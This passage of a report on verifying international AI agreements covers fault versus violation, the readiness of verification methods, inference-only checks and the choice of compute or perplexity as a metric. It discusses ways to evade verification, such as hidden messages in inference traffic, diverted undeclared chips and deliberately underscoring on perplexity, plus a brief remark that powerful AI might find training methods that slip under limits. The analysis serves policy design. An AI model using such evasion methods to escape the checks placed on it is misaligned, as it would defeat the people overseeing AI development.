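A failed check alone doesn't show what went wrong. The prover may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the verifier's software may have misjudged an unusual case. The threat of detection deters cheating much less if the prover can blame every anomaly on a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

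The parties therefore need to measure the normal fault rate before the agreement starts. They also need to agree in advance how much more the prover must reveal after each unexplained failure, until both sides can tell whether it was an error or a violation. Cankaya does not specify the details. This is easier for a domestic regulator, which can order the company to explain the failure and let a court decide.

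### How ready are the methods?

Several assessments of the whole field since late 2024 broadly agree that the technical methods a treaty needs most aren't ready.

Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, found that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of research and development. But they thought countries with enough political will could probably verify many agreements soon, because greater access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

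Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance without the others, so a failure in one need not ruin the system. The three that rely on people need the least preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal those accomplices are. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues give no timetable, and they consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

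According to the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, states could already verify a project that pools their AI resources, because the members see enough of it to notice misuse. The report estimates that verifying rules on data-centre computing would take five years of serious effort to develop, which means mid-2030 if the work had begun when the report came out. This estimate allows for rapid improvements in algorithms and for training spread over many small sites, both of which would make verification harder.

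Rules on AI-enabled weapons are the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of them even after five years, because weapons move around and militaries keep them secret. This is a problem for the agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions, which is close to this kind of rule.

Ansari (2026) also finds that the tools most useful for a treaty are the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become common enough. If work began in April 2026, when the paper appeared, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may become less concentrated, which would make it harder to get the metering hardware into every new chip.

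Some of these judgements are already out of date. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that recent governance studies considered zero-knowledge proofs impractical for frontier AI. They are still impractical for training, but FlashProve has made them practical for a sample of short requests to a very large model. Exact reruns also need far fewer computing resources than before, which strengthens the case for recomputation. Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Kimpson's experiments now provide figures, but only from one GPU and from simulations.

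Progress on hardware has been slower. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that an add-on guarantee processor would take less than two years, but they didn't predict that anyone would do the work. An agreement in the next year or two would have to rely mainly on inspectors, existing records and whatever instruments engineers could add to existing chips.

### Checking only the use of existing models

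One way to simplify verification is to ban large training runs on monitored chips and let those chips run only approved models. The verifier then has to check that the chips are doing inference (running a finished model), because, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out, most chips that can run AI can also train it.

Inference is easier to check than training. A verifier can rerun a single reply on its own because it depends only on fixed weights and a small amount of text, whereas a training step depends on weights that keep changing and on other stored data that can take up many terabytes. Network limits should also hamper training far more than inference. Checking inference also doesn't require the developer to reveal how it trains its models. Some supporters would therefore start with inference and examine finished models until checks on training are ready.

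The main counterargument is that training has become harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing time goes to inference, as the model attempts tasks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal assessment based on about a week's work, concluded that for this reason existing prototypes would probably fail to slow training.

It gave three improvements, any one of which would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

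- The verifier accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computing or memory.
- It wipes the servers' memory every few minutes.
- It reruns outputs accurately enough that hidden messages could take up less than 0.01% of the traffic.

At the time, nobody had demonstrated any of these measures. Amodo Design estimates that a wipe would take 43 minutes, which is far too slow. Rinberg and colleagues' 0.5% limit on hidden information is 50 times the target, though exact reruns could lower it. The assessment's author later became more hopeful, saying that the memory checks and reruns were probably workable and that someone would probably build prototypes of some of the measures within months.

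Even these improvements would work only until developers found new training methods that fit within the limits. The author guessed that this would take developers at least a year, but that powerful AI might find such methods much faster.

Undeclared chips make the problem worse. According to the same assessment, intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%. Chips should be easier to count, but the author still thought a diversion would be hard to notice if China had moved 5% of its chips to secret sites.

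Even with a perfect record of a model's replies, use-only verification also can't show how much compute the model's training took, which is the measure used in current law. A treaty that slowed development rather than halting it would have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. Checking use seems the more practical place to start for a temporary halt, but verifiers will need to check training as well for any other purpose.

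### Is compute still the right thing to measure?

A verified compute figure is useful to a regulator only if it helps predict what the model can do. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. Baker and colleagues make the broader point that proving a model stayed under a compute limit doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger.

Better algorithms weaken the connection between compute and capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth of AI capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that covered only models above the American threshold would miss them. Kaplan added that public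 estimates of their compute had usually been too high, which is another reason for regulators not to rely on such estimates.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring perplexity as well. This is a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next,

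perplexity = e^(average of ln(1/p))

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity, considered alongside other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

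Perplexity is an attractive measure because a better algorithm lowers it even if the amount of compute stays the same. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

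Pachocki acknowledged this gap and three other problems: perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could solve the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared set of test documents. They worry more that a company could make a capable model score badly, which means auditors would have to read its training code and data. They still support the proposal as a first standard that others could improve.

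A remote verifier can test perplexity just by running the model, which gives it one practical advantage over training compute. But a developer under a limit on perplexity benefits from a bad score, just as a prover under a compute cap benefits from a slow answer to a puzzle. The developer could also have a better model that it hasn't declared. Compute has a physical ceiling, because a known number of chips can do only so many operations in a month whatever their owner does, but nothing similar limits how good an undeclared model might be.

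Regulators could also count compute by purpose instead of by model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research to make models more capable, and a limit reduces this to 19%, with most of the difference going to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by about a year.

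This would apply to a company's work even if no single model crossed a threshold, and it would cover reinforcement learning. But the auditor would have to decide which experiments count as capability research, and companies have a strong incentive to call them something else. Anthropic also kept METR from assessing the division of compute between capability and safety work.

Limits on compute and perplexity also share a weakness that Larsen and colleagues call overhang. Companies could keep discovering better algorithms while a limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended. A rival could also steal the algorithms. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on algorithms too, but such research leaves much less physical evidence than a training run does.

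Cankaya thinks totals of any kind are too crude for a treaty. A verifier can't learn much from a model's training FLOP, or from the share of compute that goes to training, about whether a state runs only approved models or uses them for forbidden purposes such as covert influence campaigns. To check rules like these, Cankaya wants evidence that uniquely identifies every run of every model, and asks readers whether this is trying to do too much. Such evidence would let a verifier check almost any rule, but it would also require a far more detailed record of a rival's activities than a FLOP count does.
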